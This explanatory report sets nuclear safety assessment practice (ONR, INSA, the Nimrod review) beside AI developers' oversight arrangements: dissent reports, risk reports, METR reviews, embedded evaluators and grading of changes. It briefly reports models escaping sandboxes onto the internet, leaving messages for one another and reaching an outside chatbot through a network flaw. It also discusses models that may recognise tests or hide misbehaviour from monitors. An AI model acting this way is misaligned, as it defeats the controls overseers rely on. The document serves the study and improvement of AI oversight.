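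Assessors normally start once the authors have a complete draft that their own colleagues have checked, and finish before the papers go to the NSC. By the time an assessor finds a basic flaw, the licensee may already have bought the pump. Starting earlier makes mistakes cheaper to fix, but it can turn the assessor into an adviser who later has to judge their own remedies. One workable compromise is to let assessors comment on early drafts without proposing remedies. For example, they can object that the evidence on vibration is thin, and the authors then have to decide whether to run more tests or choose a different pump.

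The assessor begins with the main claim, here that the reactor stays safe with the new pump, and works down through the supporting claims to the evidence. The assessor checks whether the test results come from this model of pump, at the temperatures found in this reactor, and whether the writers have assumed that an operator will notice an alarm within ten minutes and, if so, on what grounds. The hardest question is whether the system could fail in a way the writers did not list, because nothing in the document prompts the assessor to ask it.

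Checking a safety argument's assumptions is harder than checking its arithmetic. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts (0.001 × 0.001). But the pumps may come from the same faulty batch, or a technician may have fitted the same wrong part to both. Engineers often allow for this with a "beta factor", β, the share of one pump's failures that would also disable the other. If p is the chance that one pump fails, the chance of losing both is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the chance is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than the first estimate. Repeating the original multiplication would not reveal this problem, so a good assessor asks why the writers treated the failures as unrelated.

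Assessors usually record their objections in a numbered log. For each one, the authors must change the case, supply more evidence or explain why no change is necessary, and the assessor decides whether the reply is good enough. The assessor's power to make that decision separates an INSA from ordinary peer review, where an author can ignore a comment. If the two sides can't agree, the assessor needs a way to escalate the matter, and the Safety Directors Forum recommends a route outside the oversight function's management chain. ONR also expects the board to see the actions that result from independent challenge and to track them until they are complete.

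At the end, the assessor signs a statement for the NSC and for the managers who will approve the work. EDF, which runs Britain's working reactors, calls it an INSA approval statement. It should identify the version of the safety case, what the assessor did and did not examine, and any conditions, such as an inspection of the pump after its first 500 hours. The signature means that a competent person who did not write the case finds its argument adequate, but line management remains responsible for the pump.

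### Why the committee does not assess the case itself

ONR keeps the NSC out of INSA partly because nobody may assess their own work, a rule it takes from the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, which compares and aligns national standards. If NSC members assessed the pump's safety case, they would later be advising on their own assessment. When other people assess it, the committee can ask them what they spent their time on, which objection took longest to resolve and whether the case's authors conceded anything.

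The jobs also call for different people. An INSA of the pump might need a specialist in rotating machinery for three weeks. The NSC needs members who can tell when the specialist has missed something outside rotating machinery, such as a plan to install the pump while half the maintenance team is on another job. If the same people did both reviews, they would probably overlook the same things each time.

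The rule against assessing one's own work is hard to apply because people can have ties to a safety case they did not write. An assessor who approved last year's version, or recommended the test method used in this one, has some stake in it. In a small specialist field, the assessor may have trained the author. ONR does not try to list every such tie, but it expects the licensee to make independence a stated requirement of the role and to be able to demonstrate it, which means keeping some evidence.

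### The Nimrod safety case

Appointing an independent assessor is no use if the assessor does not do the work. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes an example. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had mostly drawn up for the Ministry of Defence, should have exposed this danger. The ministry had also hired another company, QinetiQ, as its independent adviser.

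Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ was well placed to notice, but it approved the work without clarifying its own role or reading BAE Systems' reports, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting at which the ministry was to accept the work. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

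QinetiQ had not written the safety case and belonged to a different company from the authors, so an organisation chart would have shown no problem with its independence. A list of its objections would have been more revealing, because an assessor who had looked at the reports would almost certainly have asked about the hazards the authors had marked as open.

### OpenAI's dissent reports

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026. The safety case for a frontier training run must cover alignment training, the containment of the model in sealed-off environments, and monitoring. Once it is complete, someone else writes a dissent report, which identifies holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, each with a veto over the run, then review the case.

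A formal assessment has advantages over an informal review. The objections are in writing, the people who wrote the safety argument can't ignore them, and they arrive before the company starts or continues the training run. It is also easier to criticise a colleague's work when the company has assigned you to do so than when you have to volunteer.

The dissenter's independence depends on where that person works. 卜 describes the report's author as 另一团队成员, which can mean another member of the team or a member of another team. A colleague on the training team has the same manager and deadline as the authors, and may have built part of the monitoring that the case relies on. That person would fail ONR's test of independence. Someone from another team could pass it, unless that team is waiting to build a product on the model. OpenAI could settle the question by listing the teams that a dissenter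 may come from and having someone outside the training team's management choose the person.

In an INSA, the assessor decides whether the authors have answered an objection. In the sequence that 卜 describes, the training team replies, and senior leaders then judge the dissent and the reply together. These leaders include the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, whose own departments do the training. A dissenter who found the reply evasive would need a way to say so in writing before the meeting.

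In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal deployment, which would let a dissenter check the safety case against what the models did. It also asks for monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. A sensible dissenter would ask what would catch an unknown type, and whether the people who built the monitors also invented the misbehaviour used to test them.

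OpenAI makes the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and includes safety in performance reviews. This gives the leader a reason to produce a sound case, but also a reason to hope for a mild dissent report. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, so there is little evidence yet of what the dissent reports are like.

Whether people write frank dissent reports will depend partly on what they expect to happen afterwards. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues warn that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side. Even so, anyone asked to write the next dissent report will know that a leader of the programme was dismissed, and OpenAI would do well to promise in writing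 not to penalise dissenters for what they report.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* is structured like a safety case. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings sets out its core argument in eight numbered claims, two of which have supporting claims. A reader can therefore check, as an INSA assessor would, whether the supporting claims adequately support the main ones.

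Claim 3 is a good place to try independent assessment. In it, Anthropic states that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models concerned, but each of the four supporting claims is weaker than that. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and, separately, on its alignment assessment. It rates it only "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with adversarially designed training and, separately, on how it trained these models.

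Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong conclusion, but not if they share a weakness, as the two pumps did. A model that can tell when it is being tested might pass the alignment assessment without deserving to, and earlier models might have built up their good record in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such awareness may be more common than it believes. An assessor would want to know whether, in that case, the argument still justifies moving from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", and by how much. The appeal to earlier models also resembles the appeal to thirty years of safe Nimrod flights. The earlier record is some evidence of safety, provided the new models are similar enough to the old ones.

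Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot report in 2025. The team was a sensible choice because its job is to look for flaws in the company's safety work. But risk reports also use tests of the kind the team runs as evidence, so readers should check that no reviewer is judging their own experiments. The August 2026 report covers changes to how Anthropic governs and reviews these documents, as well as the review before internal deployment.

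The same report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment argument. Claude can read a long technical document quickly and may well find inconsistencies that tired people miss. But it cannot count as an independent assessor, because the argument is about whether Claude models are trustworthy, and if they are not, the review is unreliable too.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

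METR has assessed Anthropic's reports from outside. In October 2026 three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after the company commented but did not alter its conclusions.

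Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

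An INSA assessor would find this result awkward, because the conclusion holds but for a different reason from the one the authors emphasise. If a reactor is safe mainly because it runs at low power, the safety case should make that plain, and the licensee needs a new case before it raises the power. A risk report that depends on limited capabilities is likewise valid only for a short time, because Anthropic is always training more capable models.

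The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR could not check the report against the underlying records, so it was in the position of a nuclear assessor who has the full safety case but none of the test data.

METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. The section covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models of mid-July. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it concluded that the August report had understated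 how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

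The company has a fair point, since publishing a safety review should not speed up the thing under review. Nuclear safety cases also contain sensitive material, but ONR can demand to see a licensee's safety case, whereas METR reads Anthropic's because Anthropic agreed to it. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It is hard to tell from the timing alone how much METR's work influenced the statement.

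### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, explains that this was too late because some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment. Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, testing a finished model won't reveal whether the company's monitors cover every internal use.

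In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms the assessors have published and on quotations collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it assesses | What it can examine |
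|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help with monitoring and debugging | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far; possibly its monitors as well | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
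| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

Both pilots are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week exercise beginning in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

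Apollo Research's task is the most like an INSA. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any attempt would be visible in their reasoning. An assessor can try to disprove each of these. METR may set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI has selected, which is useful, but it would be more useful if METR could also choose the run.

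Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. In ONR's terms, Goodfire is mostly an adviser, so OpenAI may benefit a great deal from its advice but shouldn't count the work as independent challenge.

#### Access and staff

Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because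 employees tell an assessor what is missing, the information least likely to be in a document.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Some limits are also reasonable, because Slack contains trade secrets and personal matters unrelated to safety, and every outsider with full access could leak them. But a rule that requires unapproved employees to go through the company before anyone hears their concerns will deter those with the most to lose. Assessors should be able to hear these employees first and negotiate about publication later.

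Transluce deals with refusals of access better. It can request more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The Safety Directors Forum makes a similar recommendation, that an oversight function's mandate should state any exclusions.

#### Disputes

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and, as a last resort, raise the matter with the SSC directly. This gives the assessor a route around management, as nuclear practice recommends. But a complaint about a missing dataset in the fourth week of a six-week pilot needs an answer within days, and the SSC's members are part-time directors with no known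 staff of their own.

#### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for these assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the AI safety field is small enough to need them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the company might still benefit from another offer, and ONR's test covers likely benefits as well as present ones.

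A sound cooling-off rule would therefore bar assessors from joining OpenAI soon after assessing it, and bar staff who recently left an assessor for OpenAI from handling their former colleagues' requests. OpenAI also reviews and approves individual Transluce staff, and may screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Transluce should be able to report any rejections, because OpenAI could use this power to keep out a critic. Money is less of a worry in this pilot because Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

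#### Publication

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is ordinary good practice for a security hole, but it makes less sense for a weak safety argument, which no outsider can exploit.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. Requiring attestation is reasonable because it stops an assessor from publishing a misunderstanding and commits the company to a statement that others can later check. But OpenAI could decline to attest to embarrassing information.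 Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers may never learn what the employee said.

Transluce faces a tighter restriction, because it may not publish any results about internal-only models, which customers can't examine for themselves. Its complete findings go unredacted to the SSC. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, the only people outside Transluce and OpenAI's management to read about it would be the committee's few members, some of whom also sit on OpenAI's board.

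### An internal audit function

All these outside assessors depend on access that the developer grants and can reduce next time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little without enough access, resources or influence on real decisions. An assessor who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften criticism. Unless a law requires the audit, the company can end it at any time.

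Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a partial answer in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees who check the company's risk management and, as in the SaferAI design, report to the board rather than to senior management. Banks and listed companies have long had such teams. Schuett argued that AI developers particularly need one because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and the risks are inherently hard to assess. The auditors could find practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than managers do. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

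Auditors would work alongside the person who reads each safety case. They would take, say, ten past cases and check whether the company had appointed a dissenter every time, whether the dissenter had really come from elsewhere, and whether anyone had followed up the objections. They could also check whether outside assessors received the material they asked for. This is easier for an employee with a standing right to read internal records than for a visitor with six weeks on site. The auditors in OpenAI's September guidelines, who have access to safety cases, could grow into this role if they reported to the board.

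Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last point is serious in AI, where few people agree on what good practice is. Auditors from banking would know how to trace a decision through the files but might not notice that a monitoring test was too easy. Access is less of a problem for internal auditors than for outsiders, but the company still controls their budget and can tell them that a project is too secret. A UK nuclear licensee also controls its assessors' budget, but LC 36 requires it to control organisational changes that could affect safety. These include changes to the staff who provide independent challenge, and ONR can ask how the licensee controlled them.

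Because insiders see more and outsiders are freer to object, a developer that wants a reliable assessment probably needs a dissenter on every safety case, an audit team that checks the dissenters, and an outside organisation that can look at the work of both.

### Records that would prove the separation

A developer can show that its assessors are separate from its authors with documents that it would produce anyway in the course of a decent assessment:

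- the letter or message appointing the assessor, with the name of the person who chose them and the person they report to
- the assessor's signed declaration of any earlier work on the model, the tests or the safety case
- the edit history of the safety case, which shows who wrote what
- the log of objections, with each reply, the date, and the name of the person who accepted it
- a list of what the assessor asked to see and what the company refused
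- the signed conclusion, naming the version assessed and anything left out
- the minutes showing that the board or the SSC received the objections that were still open

The edit history is the easiest of these to check and one of the most informative. Most companies write such documents in software that records every change automatically, so anyone with access to the file can find out in a few minutes whether the assessor drafted part of the argument.

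The log of objections takes more effort to read but is more informative. Many entries about wording and none about assumptions would suggest a superficial assessment. If many objections were closed the evening before a training run, that would suggest they were resolved in a hurry. It also matters who closed the entries, because the assessment is not really independent if the author of the safety argument can mark objections as resolved.

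Much of this material is too sensitive to publish in full. A developer could let its auditors and board committee see everything, and publish a few figures for each safety case: how many objections the assessor raised, how many led to a change, how many remained open when the company went ahead, and how many requests for access it refused. A new kind of safety case should attract many objections, so a large number is not in itself a bad sign. If twenty cases in a row went through unchanged, either the authors are unusually good or the assessors have stopped looking for problems, and somebody should read a few of the cases to find out which.

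## Deciding which changes must be reviewed

Assessors and committees can question a change only if somebody refers it to them. Engineers at a power station make many changes, most of them harmless, and a nuclear safety committee (NSC) that reviewed them all would have little time for the dangerous ones. A licensee therefore grades each proposed change and matches the level of review to the grade. AI developers also match review to risk, but they mostly grade the model, which can stay the same while people change what it is connected to and who monitors it.

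### How a licensee grades a modification

LC 22 covers modifications and experiments on existing plant, and ONR's licence condition handbook defines both terms broadly. A modification is any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. Replacing a worn cooling pump with an identical one therefore counts, as does rewriting the safety case without touching the pump. An experiment is any test or non-routine activity outside commissioning and scheduled maintenance. Tests can be dangerous, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its turbine could keep the cooling pumps running in a power cut.

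The licensee must classify each modification or experiment by its safety significance. In a guide to LC 20, the equivalent condition for plant under construction, ONR adds that the classification should allow for "the modification being inadequately conceived or executed". The person grading the change therefore assumes that it has gone wrong and asks what could follow. A new pump is inadequately conceived if it is too weak for a hot summer, and inadequately executed if a technician fits a seal backwards. In a reactor's cooling system, either mistake could damage the fuel, so the grade is high. In the heating system of the site's offices, the same mistakes would only make the offices cold. The engineers' skill does not lower the grade for the reactor pump, because the review is meant to catch mistakes that skilled people make.

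Making a change can also be hazardous. While fitters replace one of two pumps, for example, the reactor depends on the other. ONR warns in its guide to LC 22 that a badly planned or performed modification can cancel out the benefits of updating the plant.

Licensees write their own scales for grading changes, and a simple one might have four grades. A change in the top grade would go through an independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA) and then to the NSC, and ONR might have to consent before work began. A change in the second grade would need an INSA but no committee meeting. An engineer from outside the project would check the paperwork for a change in the third grade, and line managers would decide on fourth-grade changes on their own. Whatever the scale, ONR expects the most safety-significant modifications to reach the NSC.

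An engineer who suggests a grade for their own proposal has a reason to suggest a low one, since a low grade means fewer reviewers and an earlier start. Someone outside the project should therefore confirm the grade. Under LC 3, which deals with property, a licensee that wants to lease out part of its site must document why it put the lease in a particular class. If engineers also documented their reasons for grading a modification, an inspector could dispute the grade separately from the safety case.

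Large changes must also be made in stages. The licensee might install the pump while the reactor is shut down, test it alone, then run the reactor at low power before returning to full power. ONR can require its consent before each stage. It can also order the licensee to stop work, which then cannot restart without ONR's consent. LC 36 requires similar grading for organisational changes, so a plan to halve the maintenance team needs a grade and a written justification, and ONR can halt it.

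### What the committee must see

Under LC 13(1), a matter can reach the NSC in four ways. Another licence condition, or the licensee's arrangements under one, may require the committee to consider it, as with major modifications. ONR may specify an arrangement or document, such as the site's emergency plan, along with any later changes to it. ONR may also specify any other matter on the site that affects safety. The licensee may refer anything else it thinks the committee should see. ONR prefers not to use these powers, and expects the licensee to include everything relevant from the start.

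The licensee lists these matters in a schedule so that NSC members know what is coming, when, and what they will have to do with each item. The schedule also goes to the NSC for advice, so members can object if something is missing. The committee's secretariat keeps it up to date.

Some papers go to the NSC for advice and others only for information. Members give no formal advice on information papers, though they may raise points for the author to consider. A licensee might therefore label a paper as information to avoid awkward advice. ONR expects the licensee's periodic review of the NSC to examine the choice between the two labels.

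ONR also wants the committee to look beyond individual safety cases and consider staffing, outsourcing, safety culture, suppliers and the combined effect of several reorganisations. A site could lose its best engineers over three years without the loss showing up in the review of any one modification.

The terms of reference that ONR approves exclude matters that concern only security, because ONR has no power under the site licence to approve security arrangements. The NSC may still consider security where it could affect nuclear safety. An AI developer should not copy this division, because isolating a model from the internet is both a security and a safety measure.

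### Urgent safety proposals

Sometimes a licensee can't wait for the next meeting, for example when staff find a crack in a pipe and engineers want to fit a temporary clamp the same night. LC 13(11) lets the licensee seek advice outside a properly constituted meeting, under arrangements that the NSC has already considered and ONR has approved. ONR expects the licensee to consult as many members as practicable, including an independent one where possible, and to tell ONR as soon as it can. The proposal must then go to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity.

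A licensee may use this route only for genuine safety proposals, not for "operational or commercial convenience". ONR expects the proposal to arise from an incident of the kind covered by LC 7. A late restart does not qualify, even if the delay costs the company a million pounds a day.

An AI developer needs a similar route for urgent changes, such as replacing a monitor that has stopped working. Stopping a model should not require a committee's advice. The developer would be tempted to use the urgent route when a rival releases a better model. A simple test is whether the proposal would still be urgent if the company had no competitors.

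### Triggers at OpenAI

OpenAI's main trigger for review is a model's capability. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High capability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

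OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. Two of these are that the danger could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that OpenAI can measure the capability behind it. A danger that OpenAI cannot yet measure well becomes at most a "research category", which mainly leads to more study, although some research categories also bring extra requirements for models already at High or Critical. Under LC 22, by contrast, a cautious licensee that could not tell what a modification might do would put it in the top grade.

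OpenAI's reviews can hold up training and keep a product off the market. In August 2026 the company concluded that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. After this and the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, put its largest planned run on hold and required its strictest security for work on Astra, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical grade, the first the company had given. Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

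In August OpenAI promised a rewritten framework, meant to cover training and deployment together. In September it was still working on a framework to codify its training guidelines. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in mid-November, still assesses models against the tracked categories and the High and Critical grades.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds triggers for models already in use. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must carry out a risk assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The framework's examples of such grounds are further training that materially changes what a model can do, new connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. Its threshold of 50 deaths is also far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, so it covers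 a risk of a hundred deaths, which would be too small for the Preparedness Framework to track.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases several models a year could rely on this exception often, although customers may keep using the older model.

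The reviews OpenAI described in November are closer to the stages in LC 22. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Before a model leaves its sandbox, or sealed-off environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow its actions. OpenAI treats this step as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

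The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may check the decisions at each stage, whereas a nuclear safety committee (NSC) has a schedule that lists in advance the decisions it must review.

### Triggers at Anthropic

Anthropic used to rely more on measured changes in its models. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic's current arrangements include the periodic risk report, the review before internal deployment and the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

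In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a trial rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research that makes models more capable). This use may have the most lasting effects, because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successors.

The two-week wait gives staff time to find problems, but if it expires on its own, nobody has to decide that the model is ready. A nuclear hold point ends when a named person releases it. Anthropic could turn the wait into a hold point by naming someone who must state in writing, on or after the fourteenth day, that the tests are complete and what the results were.

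Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Acting before anything goes wrong is commendable, but the delay depended on his judgement rather than on a trigger that would bind his successor.

### Changes that fall between the triggers

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. Under LC 22, the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the incident would have counted as an experiment and needed its own grade. To grade it, someone would have had to consider what could happen if a model that was good at hacking found a vulnerability in its sandbox.

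OpenAI was not monitoring that model, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Grading by capability fails in this way because a developer that underestimates a model's abilities also gives it weaker safeguards. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that OpenAI's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (eWeek). A nuclear licensee also adjusts its checks to the risk it sees, but it starts its grading by assuming that somebody has made a mistake.

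OpenAI has since moved towards the nuclear method. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its recent models. It also says it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. That is sensible, though the monitoring rule still depends on someone correctly judging whether a model is as capable as Sol.

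Changes to tools, permissions and the number of copies working together are harder to cover, because staff can make them without changing the model. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, as an example of research that uses models on a larger scale than ordinary customers do. Ten thousand agents can divide up a task and pass messages to one another in ways that no test of a single agent would show. A rule that requires review only for new models would not cover the step from one agent to ten thousand.

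Faults in the surrounding computer systems matter too. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. A network setting that is part of a model's containment needs a safety grade, even if the engineer changing it thinks of the change as routine maintenance.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a developer reviews any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10% or more. Ten updates that each raise the score by 3% would together raise it by about 34% without triggering a review. The developer can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full review. OpenAI does this every six months, when it checks for changes since the last report update, but six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

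Others have also noticed that reviews start too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment of internal monitoring, alignment, and the security controls and permissions that developers give their own agents. An assessor who checked permissions every week would find many of the changes described here.

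### Five changes graded on a nuclear-style scale

The grades below are an illustration, not an official scale. They apply to an imaginary developer whose current model can find and exploit unknown security flaws with little help.

- Grade A: an error could cause serious, irreversible harm outside the company. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, a committee with outside members considers it, and the work has hold points.
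- Grade B: an error could cause serious harm inside the company, or weaken one safeguard while others still work. An independent assessor reviews the safety case and the committee receives a summary.
- Grade C: an error could cause limited damage that staff could quickly reverse. An engineer from another team checks the change.
- Grade D: an error could have no plausible effect on safety. The project team decides, and auditors look at a sample of these decisions.

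| Change | What could follow from an error | Grade | Review | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run for a larger model | A model with unknown abilities gets out of its sandbox | A | Assessor and committee before the start; hold points during training | Guidelines call for a safety case for frontier reinforcement learning | Periodic risk report |
| One more week of reinforcement learning on familiar tasks | The model learns to hide misbehaviour from one of its monitors | B | Assessor compares the model's behaviour before and after | Same guidelines, if it counts as a frontier run; monitoring when the model uses tools | Periodic risk report |
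| Access to a tool that downloads outside software | The model reaches the internet and attacks another company | A | Assessor and committee; trial in an isolated copy of the system | Monitoring; report update if new connections materially increase the risk | Periodic risk report |
| Internal deployment to all staff | The model steals data or plants flaws in later models | A | Assessor and committee; a small group of staff uses it first | Safety review, with tests of alignment and ease of monitoring | Review before internal deployment; trial 14-day wait before capabilities research |
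| Switching off a monitor for one research team | An attack by the model goes unnoticed | A | Assessor and committee, as for the work that the monitor covers | Report update if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Periodic risk report |

The download tool belongs in Grade A, even though it looks trivial. The models in the July incident got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they also used it to leave messages for one another. Grading by consequence is useful because it catches risks in infrastructure that looks routine.

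A safeguard should have the same grade as the work it protects. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, so research teams will always have a reason to ask for exemptions. An exemption for a team that summarizes published papers might be Grade C. The team in the table lets its model run code, so its exemption is Grade A.

The week of extra training is the most debatable entry. It gets a B because the tasks are familiar and the sandbox and other monitors stay in place. If the researchers changed the reward or added tasks that involve deceiving people, it would move up to A.

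OpenAI's rules are closest to the illustrative review for internal deployment and furthest from it for tools and safeguards. For tools and safeguards, the governance framework mostly applies once there are grounds to think the risk has grown, whereas LC 22 requires classification before the work begins. Anthropic's risk reports may discuss any of the five changes, and readers can learn a lot from them, but a periodic report does not stop an engineer from giving a model a new tool.

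The obvious objection is that four of the five changes are Grade A, and no developer could hold a committee meeting every time someone added a tool. The grades are high partly because the imaginary model is so dangerous. Most of the same changes would be C or D for a small model with no hacking ability. But the objection is still serious for companies that update their systems every day.

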